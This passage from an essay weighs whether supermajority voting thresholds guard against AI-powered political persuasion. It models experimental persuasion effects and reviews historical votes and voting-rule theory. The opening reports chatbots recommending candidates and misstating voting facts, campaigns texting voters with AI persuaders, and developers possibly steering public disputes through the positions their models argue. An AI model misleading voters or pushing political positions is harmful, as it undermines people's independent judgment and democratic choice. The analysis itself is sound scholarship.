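Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* raised the figure to 1.2 billion in September. PPC Land reported in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) cites a Pew survey which found that about half of American adults use chatbots and 42 percent of those users search for information with them. That is about a fifth of all adults, and only some of their searches concern politics. Still, McQue reports that chatbots have recommended candidates and got voting facts wrong, and NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who asked for help with that decision before the midterm elections.

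Campaigns have also begun to use AI persuaders. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that two organisations tried to help Chris Taylor win the 2026 election for Wisconsin's Supreme Court by running an AI assistant that texted undecided voters and offered to answer questions. Taylor won, but might have won without it. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of midterm campaigns that used similar systems, some to change voters' minds. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people in the political texting business expect AI to bring a revolution, while others think political texts are a limited and annoying tool with or without AI.

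CBS News says these systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. In a state with five million voters, a campaign that held 5,000 a day would need 100 days to reach a tenth of the electorate, and by then much of the effect on the first voters would have faded. The campaign could pay for more capacity, but voters would still have to reply and keep talking. In the experiments with human rivals, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the participants were paid.

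A popular chatbot doesn't have this problem, because its users start the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI developers could influence public disputes by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If half of voters ever heard an AI argue the same side of a moral question, it would probably be a chatbot they already used.

### Why points on a scale aren't votes

A change in someone's rating changes their yes-or-no vote only if it crosses the point where they switch sides. In the Massachusetts experiment, someone who started at 19 and moved up by the average 14.8 points would end at about 34 and presumably still vote no. Of the 501 participants, 308 started below 20 or above 80, so most were more than 30 points from the midpoint. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, the average ratings stayed on the same side of the midpoint throughout, so a vote on whether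 the acts were wrong might not have changed.

People may switch from opposition to support more easily on less familiar policies. Among people who initially opposed one of the ten British policies, 48 percent favoured it after talking to an AI about it, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. Some people would have switched without any persuasion, so the AI did not cause all of the changes in the 48 percent.

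Lin and colleagues also asked participants how they would vote. In Canada, an average gap of 10 points on the preference scale corresponded to a gap of 8 to 10 percentage points in intended votes. In the US, a gap of about 3 points corresponded to 2 to 3 percentage points. In these elections, one point on the scale matched roughly one percentage point of intended votes, or slightly less.

People's stated opinions also differ from their actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to support real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points, but support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. The approaches that changed opinions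 most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the most effective ways to change their minds but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign.

The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause. A campaign could likewise win votes by getting its supporters to the polls without changing anyone's moral opinion. Higher turnout alone would rarely be enough to meet a 60 percent rule. Suppose 100 people are evenly split and 60 percent of each side votes, so the vote is tied at 30 to 30. Supporters would need 45 votes to win 60 percent of those cast, so their turnout would have to rise to 90 percent. In the US experiment, talking to an AI that agreed with them raised people's stated likelihood of voting by only two or three points.

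### What a campaign for change would need

Suppose that voters' attitudes to a new norm follow a normal distribution and that everyone above the midpoint votes for it. Moving support from 50 to 60 percent then takes a shift of 0.25 standard deviations, and moving it to two thirds takes 0.43. If we assume a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, these shifts are 6.3 and 10.8 points.

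The immediate effect in the experiments with human rivals, 12.9 points, is larger than either. If every voter had such a conversation just before the vote, support would rise from 50 to 70 percent and the norm would pass under both rules. But no campaign talks to everyone. If a share *r* of voters has the conversation, and support among them rises from *s* to *t*, total support becomes

(1 − *r*)*s* + *rt*.

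In a low scenario, a tenth of voters talk to an AI a month before the vote. The conversation moves them by 8.5 points, the average in the *Science* experiments when the AI knew nothing about the person, and 36 percent of that effect remains when they vote. Total support rises from 50 to 50.5 percent. In a high scenario, half of voters talk to an AI just before the vote, and the conversation moves them by 12.9 points. Support rises to 69.7 percent among them and to 59.9 percent overall.

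A 60 percent rule would therefore stop the change in both scenarios, though by only a tenth of a point in the high one. The 13.9 points from the first two experiments with human rivals would bring support to 60.5 percent, enough for the change to pass. With a wider spread of opinion (a standard deviation of 30 points), support would be 58.3 percent. If points turned into votes at the rate seen in Canada, it would be about 56 percent. That is probably closer to the truth for a dispute like abortion, where many people hold strong views and few are near the midpoint.

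Even the low scenario is enough to win under simple majority rule if opinion starts evenly split. The 60 percent rule protects against current AI persuasion as long as the campaign starts with no more than about half of the voters on its side. This protection may not last, because if later models doubled the effect in the high scenario, support would reach 67 percent and the change would also pass under a two-thirds rule.

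The next table gives the share of voters a campaign would have to reach, again assuming an immediate effect of 12.9 points, with 40 percent of it remaining after a month and 1.9 points after five to ten months. "Impossible" means that reaching every voter once would not be enough.

| Goal | Just before the vote | A month before | Five to ten months before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise support from 50 to 60 percent | 51% | Impossible | Impossible |
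| Raise support from 50 percent to two thirds | 85% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Raise support from 56 to 60 percent | 21% | 50% | Impossible |
| Cut support from 62 to just under 60 percent | 10% | 25% | 68% |
| Cut support from 62 to 50 percent | 59% | Impossible | Impossible |

### What a campaign for the old norm would need

The last two rows concern a persuader who wants to keep the existing law when 62 percent of voters support a change. In the high scenario, this persuader can defeat the change under a 60 percent rule by reaching a tenth of all voters just before the vote. Under simple majority rule, the persuader would have to reach 59 percent. If half of voters are reached, support falls to 51.8 percent, so the change passes by simple majority but fails under the 60 percent rule. In the low scenario, reaching half of voters lowers support only to 61.5 percent, and the change passes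 under both rules.

These figures hold only if AI argues equally well for either side. The Massachusetts results suggest it might be less effective against change, since strong supporters moved only about 38 percent as far as strong opponents. If arguments for the old norm had only 38 percent of the 12.9-point effect, its defenders would have to reach 27 percent of voters to bring support below 60 percent. This is still far easier than raising support from 50 to 60 percent.

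In real disputes, both sides are likely to use AI. The experiments don't show what happens then, because each conversation had only one persuader. If two equally good campaigns reached the same voters and cancelled each other out, a proposal that started with 56 percent support would still fail under a 60 percent rule, even though persuasion had contributed nothing to its majority.

### What a second vote would stop

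A second vote a month later gives some of the effect time to fade. In the table below, the campaign reaches half the voters just before the first vote and then stops.

| Campaign | Support at the first vote | Support a month later | One simple-majority vote | One vote at 60 percent | Two simple-majority votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For change, starting from 45 percent | 55.1 | 49.1 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
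| For change, starting from 50 percent | 59.9 | 54.1 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| For change, starting from 56 percent | 65.4 | 60.0 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| For the old norm, against 62 percent support | 51.8 | 58.0 | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The second vote stops a campaign that briefly turned a minority into a majority, but not one that started from an even split, because even a small lasting effect keeps it ahead. With this reach, a change that starts with less than 40 percent support loses the first vote, and one that starts with more than about 46 percent wins both. The second vote therefore matters only for changes that start between those figures.

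A 60 percent rule stops more campaigns for change, including some with lasting effects. But it also lets the persuader in the last row defeat a proposal that most voters support both before and after the campaign. The two-vote rule prevents that, because the proposal keeps its majority throughout. A two-thirds rule would stop even the change that started at 56 percent, but it would also block the proposal in the last row even if no one campaigned against it.

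A longer wait makes the second vote a better filter. A campaign that starts with 48 percent support and reaches half the voters gets 58.0 percent at the first vote and 52.1 percent at a second vote a month later, so it wins both. If the second vote came five to ten months after the first, support would be down to 49.5 percent and the campaign would lose. The interval between Sweden's two votes on the abortion amendment is just under six months, which is within that range.

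This assumes that the campaign talks to each voter only once. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research. If a second round only restored the original 12.9 points, the campaign that started from 45 percent would win both votes. The campaign would have to pay for that round and persuade the same people to talk again, whereas a chatbot that people consult every week could repeat the same arguments at almost no extra cost.

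## Whom high thresholds have protected in past moral disputes

A 60 percent rule can stop a campaign for change or help a campaign against it, so its value depends partly on which it does more often. If high thresholds work as a filter, they should mostly have stopped changes that people later saw as mistakes, but if they mainly shield whoever benefits from the existing norm, they should have stopped changes that a lasting majority wanted. We can compare past cases by asking how the vote went, what threshold applied, whether a simple majority would have decided otherwise, who gained, and whether the result lasted.

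### Anti-lynching bills in the US Senate

The US Senate passes bills by simple majority, but its members can debate most bills for as long as they like, so opponents can prevent a vote by refusing to stop talking, which is called a filibuster. Since 1917 senators have been able to end debate through a vote called cloture, which at first required two thirds of those voting and now requires 60 of the 100 members.

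In 1922 the House of Representatives passed the Dyer bill, which would have made lynching a federal crime, and Southern Democrats filibustered it in the Senate until the Republicans gave up. The bill also faced obstacles within the Republican Party. The Washington Post's *For 100 years the filibuster has been used to deny Black rights* (2021) recounts that leading Republicans such as William Borah refused to vote for cloture because they doubted the bill was constitutional, and that the party had been preparing for defeat from the start.

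The Senate took up another anti-lynching bill in 1938. Walter White, who led the civil rights organisation NAACP, counted 73 of the 96 senators in favour, nine more than two thirds. Time's *Black's White* reported that neutral observers were inclined to believe him. Yet the U.S. Senate's official list, *Cloture Motions*, records cloture votes of 37 to 51 in January and 42 to 46 in February, so both motions would have failed even under a simple majority rule.

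Many of the bill's supporters were unwilling to force a vote on it. Wawro (2010), in *The Filibuster and Filibuster Reform in the U.S. Senate, 1917–1975*, explains that senators at the time hesitated to limit debate even on bills they favoured, partly because they might lose influence. The Republican leader withheld his vote to make trouble for the Democratic leadership, and another senator feared opening wounds that might not heal. Without the filibuster, senators would have had to vote on the bill itself, and it would probably have passed. But Wawro warns that it is hard to know whether civil rights bills had committed majorities before the 1960s.

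The failure of federal anti-lynching bills protected white Southerners who took part in lynchings or tolerated them. Most Black Southerners could not vote, so Southern senators did not answer to the people most at risk. Congress made lynching a federal hate crime in 2022, a century after the Dyer bill failed.

The political scientists Sarah Binder and Steven Smith looked for other bills that failed because of a filibuster even though a majority of each chamber and the president seemed to favour them. Binder reports in Good Authority that they found 30 between 1917 and 1994. Exactly half concerned civil rights, including bills against lynching, poll taxes and racial discrimination in housing.

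In *Did civil rights bills account for 'half' of the bills successfully filibustered*, Specht (2022) asked other specialists about this figure. Eric Schickler thought it was about right. Gregory Koger thought the share was much lower, because his own search had found many more filibusters on other subjects. He added that civil rights bills may be easier to trace, since senators called cloture votes on them to put their positions on record, even though they knew they would lose. Wawro suspected that half was too high but didn't think it mattered much, because filibusters were still most successful against civil rights bills. None of the specialists named a harmful moral change that the filibuster had stopped.

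Supporters of minority vetoes sometimes argue that these vetoes give more weight to people who feel strongly. The filibuster did this for Southern senators, who, according to Schickler, cared much more about defeating civil rights bills than most supporters did about passing them. Opponents of other bills often didn't filibuster, and Wawro notes that many important laws passed by fairly narrow majorities between 1917 and 1946. The two-thirds requirement was thus a much more regular barrier to civil rights than to other causes.

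### The bill that cleared the bar

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in hotels, restaurants and employment. The Senate spent 60 working days on the bill, and ending debate by cloture required 67 votes at the time, according to the U.S. Senate's *Civil Rights Filibuster Ended*. The cloture motion got 71, from 44 Democrats and 27 Republicans. The bill then passed 73 to 27, according to DocsTeach's *Cloture Motion for the Civil Rights Act of 1964*.

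Defenders of high thresholds can fairly cite this law. Its sponsors had to accept changes to win over Republicans, and its broad support made it hard for opponents to dismiss as one party's project. It is still in force more than sixty years later. But the cloture requirement also delayed reform. Wawro is convinced by Binder and Smith's argument that meaningful civil rights reform would have come earlier without it. Nobody can say whether an earlier law with a narrower majority would have lasted as well.

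The filibuster can also help senators who represent most of the population, because every state has two senators whatever its population. Evans (2024), in *Senate Countermajoritarianism*, identifies 570 cloture votes between 1917 and 2022 that won a majority but still failed. In 153 of them (27 percent), the senators who blocked the measure represented more people than those who wanted to proceed; in the rest, they represented fewer. All 153 date from 1965 or later, so this defence doesn't apply to the earlier filibusters against civil rights. The two cloture votes of 1938 are not among the 570 because they did not win a simple majority.

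A party's support for the filibuster tends to depend on whether it needs it. Senate Republicans defended it in January 2022, when some Democrats wanted to remove it to pass a voting rights package. By August 2026 President Trump was pressing Republicans to abolish it for a voter ID bill, according to Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026).

### Prohibition and the Equal Rights Amendment

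An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs the approval of two thirds of each house of Congress and then three quarters of the states. The Eighteenth Amendment, which banned the making and sale of alcoholic drinks, met both requirements. The House approved it by 282 to 128 in December 1917, and 36 of the 48 states had ratified it by January 1919, with ten more following later. The Twenty-first Amendment repealed it in December 1933, less than fifteen years after its ratification.

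If the repeal of Prohibition is a sign that adopting it was a mistake, the thresholds failed to prevent that mistake. One reason may be that they applied to legislators' votes instead of the public's. Ohio's legislature ratified the Prohibition amendment, but the state's voters rejected it in a 1919 referendum by fewer than 500 votes out of about a million. The Supreme Court ruled the next year that the referendum had no effect. The Anti-Saloon League, which led the campaign for Prohibition, backed any candidate who would vote for it, regardless of their other positions. A disciplined group of voters who can swing close races may win a large majority in the legislature without persuading a large majority of the public.

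The thresholds also protected Prohibition once it was in the constitution. Any 13 states could have blocked repeal, but by 1933 opinion had moved so far that repeal met the same requirements. Defenders of high thresholds can rightly say that the mistake was correctable, though the country might have corrected an ordinary law sooner.

The Equal Rights Amendment failed under the same rules. Schwartzberg reports that thirty states had ratified it by the end of 1973 and only five more did before the 1982 deadline. Those thirty-five were 70 percent of the states, so the amendment would have passed under a simple majority or even a two-thirds rule. Seven more votes in three state senates would have ratified it: three in Nevada, two in North Carolina and two in Florida.

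Opponents of the Equal Rights Amendment needed only 13 of the 50 states to block it. The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly led a campaign that told women they would lose their husbands' financial support and their exemption from the military draft. Her campaign could concentrate on the states that had not yet ratified.

Schlafly's supporters could argue that the high threshold filtered out a hasty change, since thirty states ratified the Equal Rights Amendment quickly, before most people had heard the arguments against it, and several legislatures later voted to withdraw their approval. But Nevada, Illinois and Virginia ratified it between 2017 and 2020, long after the deadline, which suggests that support for it lasted. Women gained part of what the amendment promised through the Supreme Court, which from the 1970s interpreted the existing constitution as forbidding many laws that treat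 the sexes differently.

### Abortion and marriage in Florida

Florida requires 60 percent of the vote to amend its constitution. In November 2024 it voted on Amendment 4, which would have allowed abortion until a fetus can survive outside the womb, usually at around 24 weeks. *Florida's abortion amendment falls short of the threshold to pass* (Colombini, 2024) reports that just over 57 percent voted yes, so the state's ban on abortion after six weeks stayed in force. *Florida Amendment 4 on abortion falls short of 60% threshold* (ClickOrlando, 2024) gives the count with 99 percent of precincts reporting as 6,068,933 votes in favour and 4,547,767 against. Supporters led by about 1.5 million votes but were about 301,000 short of 60 percent.

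The six-week abortion ban that survived Florida's vote on Amendment 4 was new. It took effect in May 2024, six months before the vote, and the legislature had needed only simple majorities to pass it. As recently as 2022, Florida had allowed abortion until about 24 weeks, and Amendment 4 would have roughly restored that limit. The prudential argument for keeping a familiar rule until a large majority rejects it therefore doesn't fit this case, because the familiar rule was closer to the amendment than to the ban.

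Both sides had substantial resources for persuasion. The campaign for the amendment raised $110.69 million in cash, according to Jax Today, while state agencies ran advertisements as part of the governor's effort to defeat it. There is no record of how people would have voted without either campaign, so it is impossible to say whether the 60 percent rule stopped a majority manufactured by the campaign or helped the government defeat a genuine one.

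Florida voters had added a ban on same-sex marriage to the state constitution in 2008 under the same 60 percent rule, with 61.9 percent in favor. Ballotpedia's *Florida Amendment 2, Definition of Marriage Initiative (2008)* recounts that in August 2014 a federal judge ruled that the ban violated the US constitution and compared it to laws against interracial marriage. The threshold failed to protect same-sex couples and later stopped a majority of voters from restoring access to abortion. Opponents of abortion believe that in the second case it protected fetuses, which have no vote.

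Florida's 60 percent threshold also applies to non-moral questions. Venkatasubban (2026), in *Amendment 1 fails with less than 60% of the vote*, reports that a proposal to enlarge the state's budget reserve failed in November 2026 with 59.3 percent.

### Proposition 8 and other votes on marriage

Supporters of high thresholds have no better example than Proposition 8. In May 2008 California's supreme court struck down a ban on same-sex marriage, and in November voters amended the state constitution to restore it. The two sides together raised more than $60 million, believed to be a national record, according to JURIST's *Same-sex marriage bans approved in California, Arizona, Florida* (2008). The measure won only 52.3 percent of the vote, so a 60 percent rule would have stopped it, and later events suggest this would have been the right result. A federal court found the ban unconstitutional,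 marriages resumed in 2013, and in 2024 voters removed the ban's wording from the constitution with 62.6 percent of the vote, enough to meet a 60 percent threshold.

A 60 percent rule looks worse when applied to other states, where it would have let through most of the 2004 bans on same-sex marriage and blocked three approvals in 2012. Thirteen states added bans to their constitutions by popular vote in 2004, and eleven of those bans won more than 60 percent. In 2012, voters in Maine, Maryland and Washington approved same-sex marriage, each with less than 54 percent.

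A court had made same-sex marriage legal in California before the vote, so couples there were defending the status quo, while couples in most other states were asking for a change.

### Ireland and Switzerland

Ireland amends its constitution by a simple majority in a referendum, after parliament has approved the proposal. In 1983, 66.9 percent voted to give the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's, which prevented parliament from lifting the country's existing ban on abortion through ordinary legislation. In 2018, after a citizens' assembly had studied the question, 66.4 percent voted to remove that provision and let parliament legislate on abortion.

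Both majorities were close to two thirds, but they voted for opposite outcomes. If there is a right answer that didn't change in those 35 years, at least one majority was wrong. Both amendments would have passed under a 60 percent rule. Under a two-thirds rule, the ban would have passed and then stayed in place, because the repeal fell about 5,800 votes short. Neither amendment would have passed if it had needed the support of half of all registered voters, since about 36 percent of the electorate voted yes in 1983 and 42 percent in 2018.

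Switzerland requires a majority of voters and a majority of cantons, its member states, to amend the federal constitution. In 1959, when only men could vote, 66.9 percent voted against letting women vote in federal elections. The proposal would have failed under any of the thresholds considered here. In 1971, 65.7 percent of the men who voted and most cantons approved the change. A two-thirds rule would have blocked it by less than one percentage point.

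The 1959 vote counts against simple majority rule, but a higher threshold would not have fixed the problem. Women, half of the adult population, could not vote on their own suffrage, so they could not join a new coalition and win next time. The small canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden still excluded women from cantonal votes in 1990, when Switzerland's highest court ordered it to stop. No change in the threshold would have helped there as long as most of the canton's men opposed the reform.

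The next table applies three thresholds to the total vote in each of these referendums, leaving aside the Swiss requirement for a majority of cantons.

| Vote | In favour | Simple majority | 60 percent | Two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland 1959, women's suffrage | 33.1% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Switzerland 1971, women's suffrage | 65.7% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Ireland 1983, protecting the abortion ban | 66.9% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
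| Ireland 2018, removing that protection | 66.4% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| California 2008, banning same-sex marriage | 52.3% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| California 2024, removing the ban | 62.6% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Florida 2008, banning same-sex marriage | 61.9% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Florida 2024, abortion rights | 57.2% | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Only one of the eight proposals, Ireland's protection of its abortion ban, would have passed under a two-thirds rule, and voters later removed that protection. A 60 percent rule would have changed only two results, blocking a new restriction in one case and an expansion of rights in the other. These are well-known votes rather than a random sample, so the count is weak evidence of how often each kind of result occurs.

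### Studies of minority rights and popular votes

In *Putting Civil Rights to a Popular Vote* (1997), Barbara Gamble examined whether popular votes harm minorities. She collected American state and local ballot measures on five subjects, including racial discrimination in housing, school desegregation and gay rights. Voters approved more than three quarters of the measures that restricted civil rights, compared with about a third of ballot initiatives and popular referendums in general.

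Some of the ballot measures in Gamble's study repealed protections that elected officials had recently adopted. A 60 percent rule for repeal could have saved the protections that were narrowly repealed, which makes the study the best systematic evidence for the filter. But campaigners choose which measures go on the ballot, and they may target minorities mainly where they expect to win.

Todd Donovan and Shaun Bowler argued in a 1998 reply to Gamble that voters in small communities, which are often less diverse, were more likely to restrict minority rights than voters in large cities or whole states. Gamble's sample included many local votes, so it may exaggerate the danger of statewide ones. Also in 1998, Bruno Frey and Lorenz Goette found that Swiss voters rejected most proposals that would have restricted civil rights. Zoltan Hajnal, Elisabeth Gerber and Hugh Louch later found that Black,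 Latino and Asian voters in California were on the winning side of ballot measures almost as often as white voters overall. Latino voters did worse on the measures most relevant here, those that directly concerned minorities.

*Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (2013), by Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner, has better evidence of cause and effect. It covers about 2,400 popular votes that some Swiss municipalities once held on whether individual immigrants could become citizens. The share of ballots against applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia was about 40 percent higher than against similar applicants from richer countries in northern and western Europe.

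In 2003 Switzerland's highest court ruled against deciding naturalisation applications by secret ballot, because applicants have a right to know why they were refused. Many municipalities then gave the decision to elected councils. In *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (2019), Hainmueller and Hangartner compared about 1,400 municipalities before and after such changes and found that naturalisation rates rose by about 60 percent once politicians made the decisions. The increase was larger for groups that faced more prejudice.

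The improvement did not depend on requiring a larger majority. Councillors had to justify each refusal and knew that a court might review it, while voters could reject someone without giving a reason. Requiring 60 percent support to approve an application would have made citizenship even harder to get, and requiring it to refuse one would have helped immigrants only because that rule favors the applicant instead of the status quo. Together, the studies show that majorities sometimes treat minorities unfairly, which is a reason for some kind of safeguard, but they don't show that a general supermajority rule is the right one.

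### Countries with few vetoes and many

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1956 that there was no evidence the United States protected rights better than European democracies with far fewer constitutional checks. He thought the filibuster, equal representation of the states in the Senate and judicial review had blocked the extension of basic rights much more often than they had protected them. Dahl was writing when Southern senators could still defeat most civil rights bills. American courts have since struck down many discriminatory laws, including Florida's marriage ban, so his argument is now weaker for the courts than for the Senate.

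Anthony McGann makes a similar comparison with small European democracies such as Sweden, which political scientists often praise for governing by consensus. Their parties share power without minority vetoes because proportional representation usually forces several of them to work together. In *The Calculus of Consensus Democracy*, McGann and Latner (2013) argue that consensus democracy is therefore the simplest form of democracy, not a special one in which groups can veto one another's proposals.

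Switzerland is a counterexample in one sense, because it is strongly consensual and has many vetoes. It was among the last European democracies to let women vote, though the 1959 referendum result shows that male voters were to blame rather than the vetoes. Before 1994, minorities in Italy's parliament could often obstruct the majority, and Italian governments were notoriously unstable.

These comparisons depend heavily on how researchers classify countries. Much of the work builds on Arend Lijphart, who placed democracies along two dimensions running from majoritarian to consensual. *Rethinking Consensus vs. Majoritarian Democracy* finds these two dimensions only in Lijphart's own data. Similar measures from other sources produce three or four dimensions, which change with the countries in the sample. The consensual democracies McGann cites are also small and rich, and most have had strong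 courts or a powerful labour movement. They show that minorities can be fairly secure without a supermajority rule for ordinary laws, but not that adding such a rule would make minorities less secure.

### Votes that never took place

Thresholds also affect which proposals people make. Wawro and Schickler found that, after 1917, senators seemed to treat two thirds as a target when they built coalitions for important bills. The Senate held only 23 cloture votes between 1919 and 1960, partly because sponsors often gathered enough support in advance to discourage a filibuster. Other sponsors may have dropped bills that had 55 percent support and no prospect of more.

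A list of defeated proposals leaves out those that never reached a vote. Supporters of high thresholds can suppose that many of them were bad ideas that nobody thought worth pursuing, while critics can suppose that campaigners for unpopular minorities gave up or never started. Florida's abortion campaign had enough money and volunteers to try for the required 60 percent, but a campaign with the same public support and less money might not have reached the ballot.

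Whether a norm lasted is a poor test of whether it was right, especially if a high threshold helped it last. A norm can also lose support because circumstances change, as Prohibition did when the Depression made tax revenue from alcohol more attractive. People still disagree about which abortion results were mistakes, so the Irish and Florida votes can't show whether thresholds separate good changes from bad ones. Lynching and the exclusion of women from voting are easier to judge because few people today defend them. Thresholds made no difference to the Swiss votes on suffrage, so the clearest historical test is the Senate's treatment of civil rights. There, the high threshold mainly helped the people defending an unjust norm.

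The filibusters of anti-lynching bills tested power more than persuasion, however, because Southern senators could block the bills by continuing to talk, without convincing anyone that lynching should remain outside federal law. In most of the other cases, both sides campaigned at once, so researchers can't know how the vote would have gone without one of the campaigns. Proposition 8 comes closest to showing the effect of persuasion. In *The Prop 8 Report* (2010), the campaigner David Fleischer used the losing side's tracking polls to study the last weeks before the vote. He concluded that much of the late movement towards the ban came from parents with children at home, after advertisements warned that schools would teach children about same-sex marriage. Polls taken during a campaign can't prove that the advertisements caused the shift, but they suggest that a narrow majority might have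 depended on one frightening message.

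## Who sets the threshold, and what happens once a norm is entrenched

A campaign that wins a narrow majority can use it to change the voting rule as well as the law. If the campaign raises the threshold for repeal, its opponents will need more votes to repeal the law than the campaign needed to pass it. A society that wants a threshold to protect against persuasion therefore has to decide how to choose it, and the voters who choose it are open to persuasion too.

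### Thresholds that fail their own test

Florida voters adopted a 60 percent threshold for constitutional amendments in 2006 with 57.78 percent of the vote, 2,600,969 to 1,900,359, according to Ballotpedia. Amendments then needed only a simple majority. Under the new threshold, the same result would have fallen about 99,800 votes short. The ballot text, in the Florida House of Representatives' *HJR 1723* (2005), applies the threshold to any later amendment, so restoring the simple majority would take 60 percent, a larger share than voted for the threshold itself.

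Axios' *Why Florida requires 60% approval for constitutional amendments* (2024) reports that the Republican-controlled legislature put the rule on the ballot with the backing of the state Chamber of Commerce and the sugar industry. WUSF's *Four Florida ballot measures got over 50% but still didn’t pass* (2024) dates the effort to 2004, when voters were passing amendments that the party opposed. Supporters also had an argument that doesn't depend on who benefits. Florida TaxWatch, a research group, points out that the legislature can quickly correct an ordinary law but not a constitutional provision, and argues that basic rights deserve a higher standard than the election of temporary officials. This argument supports a high threshold, but it also suggests that the threshold itself should have had more than the 57.78 percent support it received.

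The US Constitution has a similar history. It took effect with the approval of nine of the thirteen states, but Bloom and Tebbe note that a simple majority of delegates was enough to commit each state. New York's convention approved it by 30 votes to 27.

A threshold that voters can easily change has the opposite problem. Until 2000, school bonds in California needed two thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could amend that requirement. 53.4 percent of voters then lowered it to 55 percent. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) calls this arrangement inherently unstable. A threshold restrains a majority only if that majority can't remove it, but a threshold protected in this way can outlast the support that put it in place.

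One remedy is to require a measure that sets a new threshold to meet that threshold itself. Ballotpedia's *Supermajority requirements for ballot measures* mentions that some supermajority requirements apply specifically to measures that change vote requirements. Florida had no such requirement in 2006.

### Which thresholds can survive

Barbera and Jackson ask which voting rules a society would keep if it used each rule to decide on its own replacement. A rule that requires *s* out of *n* votes to change the status quo is self-stable if no alternative rule would get *s* votes to replace it. As in Rae's committee, voters choose a rule before they know which proposals will come up, and each wants to be on the winning side as often as possible. Unlike Rae's voters, some expect to favour change more often than others.

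In one of their examples there are ten voters. Six are reformers, who each have a 99 percent chance of favouring any given change, and four are traditionalists, who each have a 1 percent chance. If exactly three people favour a change, they are almost certainly all reformers, so a given reformer has slightly less than an even chance of being one of them and would rather the change failed. If four favour it, her chance is about two in three, and she would rather it passed. Her ideal rule therefore requires four votes. A traditionalist's ideal rule requires eight, because a change with eight supporters almost certainly has at least two of the four traditionalists behind it.

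| Votes needed now | Who would vote to change the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Everyone prefers 4 | Rule changes |
| 4 | Four traditionalists prefer 8 | Rule changes |
| 5 or 6 | Six reformers prefer 4 | Rule changes |
| 7 | Six reformers prefer 4, four traditionalists prefer 8 | Rule stays |
| 8 | Six reformers prefer 4 | Rule stays |
| 9 or 10 | Everyone prefers 8 | Rule changes |

Only thresholds of 7 and 8 votes are self-stable. A simple majority, which is 6 votes here, is not, because the reformers can lower the threshold to 4. But a 4-vote rule is hardly workable, since four people could pass a change and four others could reverse it. If the society rules out thresholds of half or less, then 6, 7 and 8 are all self-stable, and the voters will keep whichever they started with. So the fact that a threshold has lasted doesn't show that it suits the society better than a lower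 one.

In this model, if each voter is as likely as the others to favour change, they all prefer simple majority rule, even when they are all very conservative. Whatever the split, each voter is more likely to be in the larger group, so each wants the larger group to win. People disagree about thresholds because they expect to favour change more or less often than their neighbours. This fits Florida, where the party in power wanted a higher threshold after losing votes on amendments.

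Barbera and Jackson also prove that a voting system is self-stable in every society if a simple majority decides ordinary questions and changing that rule takes unanimity. At least one voter will always object to any change in the threshold, whether up or down. No country could work this way, but the result shows that entrenchment can protect majority rule as well as restrict it. If Florida had required 60 percent to depart from simple majority rule, it would have kept that rule.

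Abramowitz and colleagues instead let voters care about the threshold directly. Each voter has an ideal threshold and prefers those closer to it. Suppose that among 100 voters, 35 want simple majority rule, 10 want 60 percent and 55 want two thirds. If a simple majority sets the threshold, the 55 can impose a two-thirds rule even though they are well short of two thirds of the voters. Abramowitz and colleagues propose choosing the highest threshold that is met by the share of voters who want a threshold at least that high. Here that is 60 percent, because 65 voters want 60 or more but only 55 want anything higher. They prove that any lower threshold would be voted out under its own rule.

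Florida's rule fails this test. Anyone who wanted a threshold of at least 60 percent would have voted for the rule in 2006, and it received 57.78 percent of the vote, so at most that share of voters wanted such a threshold.

Abramowitz and colleagues also warn against making rules too hard to change, since people who can't amend a constitution may reject it altogether. But if changing a supermajority rule is easier than meeting it, a frustrated majority will change it. They cite the US Senate's "nuclear option", by which a simple majority of senators ended the 60-vote requirement for most nominations in 2013 and for Supreme Court justices in 2017.

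In both models, every ballot counts equally. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) drops that assumption. Three members of Rae's committee of five, for example, would win more often if they voted to exclude the other two. In one version of Gafni's model, dictatorship is the only rule that the people living under it could never vote to replace. These results support the exception to majority rule that many majoritarians make for votes about who may vote. Gafni doubts, however, that a higher threshold for changing the rules is reliable protection, because a majority that controls budgets, appointments and emergency powers can make the threshold ineffective in practice.

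### The votes of 2026

In November 2026, three states voted on 60 percent rules, and each proposal needed only a simple majority to pass. The table includes earlier votes on thresholds for comparison.

| Vote | Proposed requirement | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, 2006 | 60 percent for constitutional amendments | 57.8% |
| South Dakota, 2018 | 55 percent for constitutional amendments | 45.7% |
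| South Dakota, 2022 | 60 percent for measures that raise taxes or spend $10 million or more | 32.6% |
| Missouri, August 2026 | A majority in each of eight congressional districts for initiatives | 19.7% |
| North Dakota, November 2026 | 60 percent for constitutional amendments | 43.8% |
| South Dakota, November 2026 | 60 percent for constitutional amendments | 42.4% |
| Utah, November 2026 | 60 percent for initiatives that raise taxes | 38% (early returns) |

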